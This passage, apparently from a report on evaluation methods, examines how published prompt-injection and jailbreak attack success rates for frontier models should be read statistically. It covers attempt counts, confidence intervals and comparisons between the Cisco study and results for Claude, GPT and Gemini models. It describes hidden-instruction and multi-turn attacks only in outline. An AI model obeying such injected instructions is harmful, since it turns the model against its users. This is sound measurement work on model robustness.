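Some published release rules set a limit but not a sample size, at least in press accounts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes several Cisco rules, including one to hold a model for further review if its ASR for the most successful attack techniques rises by more than three percentage points. If the old and new versions both have a θ of 20%, then with 100 attempts on each, the new version will look more than three points worse about 27% of the time. With 2,000 attempts on each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

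### What developers and institutes publish

For some of its prompt injection tests, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, Anthropic reports how many attempts the attacker was allowed. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by product surface, number of attempts and use of safeguards. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every scenario had a θ of 17.8%, virtually all would have been broken by then, so some must have been much harder to attack than others.

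In a restricted coding environment, the same card reported a 0% success rate across 200 attempts. If there were 200 independent attempts in total, the one-sided 95% upper bound on θ is 1.5%. If 200 was the budget for each scenario, calculating the bound also requires the number of scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that attacks in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. Professional red-teamers also attacked the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training.

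The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial from a wider population, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a good result, but the headline's "may have solved" overstates it.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a different benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% within 15 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The quoted passage ranks Opus 5 as the most robust model but gives no counts or intervals. If we treat the two results as independent samples, a 0.6-point gap could easily be chance with 1,000 scenarios per model, but not with 10,000.

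In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes a small drop in the model's election-integrity results as "within the margin of error". It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To interpret the first statement, a reader needs the margin's confidence level and the method used to calculate it, and to interpret the second, the number and strength of the attacks.

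OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of attempts. The difference between these figures doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the first is a share of scenarios, the second is a share of attempts, and the types of attack also differed.

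The 0.05% rate also needs a count, because one success in 2,000 attempts would give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.001% to 0.28%, while 50 in 100,000 would give 0.037% to 0.066%. Help Net Security also describes a test with ten data-theft tasks in which the attacker succeeded more often than a comparison model, but the article doesn't give the number of successes.

In the Cisco study, which was done outside Google, Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 18.1% for single-turn attacks and 73.3% for multi-turn attacks. SC Media also reports that the study covered 15 models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 1,456 multi-turn conversations.

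These totals let a reader check some of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a lower single-turn ASR than Claude Opus 4.6 (2.7% against 3.6%) but a higher multi-turn ASR (24.7% against 16.2%). If Cisco divided the tests evenly, each model had about 2,000 single-turn prompts and 97 conversations. Newcombe's 95% interval for the multi-turn difference then runs from about −3 to 20 points. The interval for the single-turn difference also includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the models' ranking reverses between single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

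Government institutes have published methods that quantify the uncertainty in headline rates like these. NIST's announcement gives a 95% confidence interval for each model and names the method used to calculate each interval. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software, described earlier, gives posterior distributions for grouped results.
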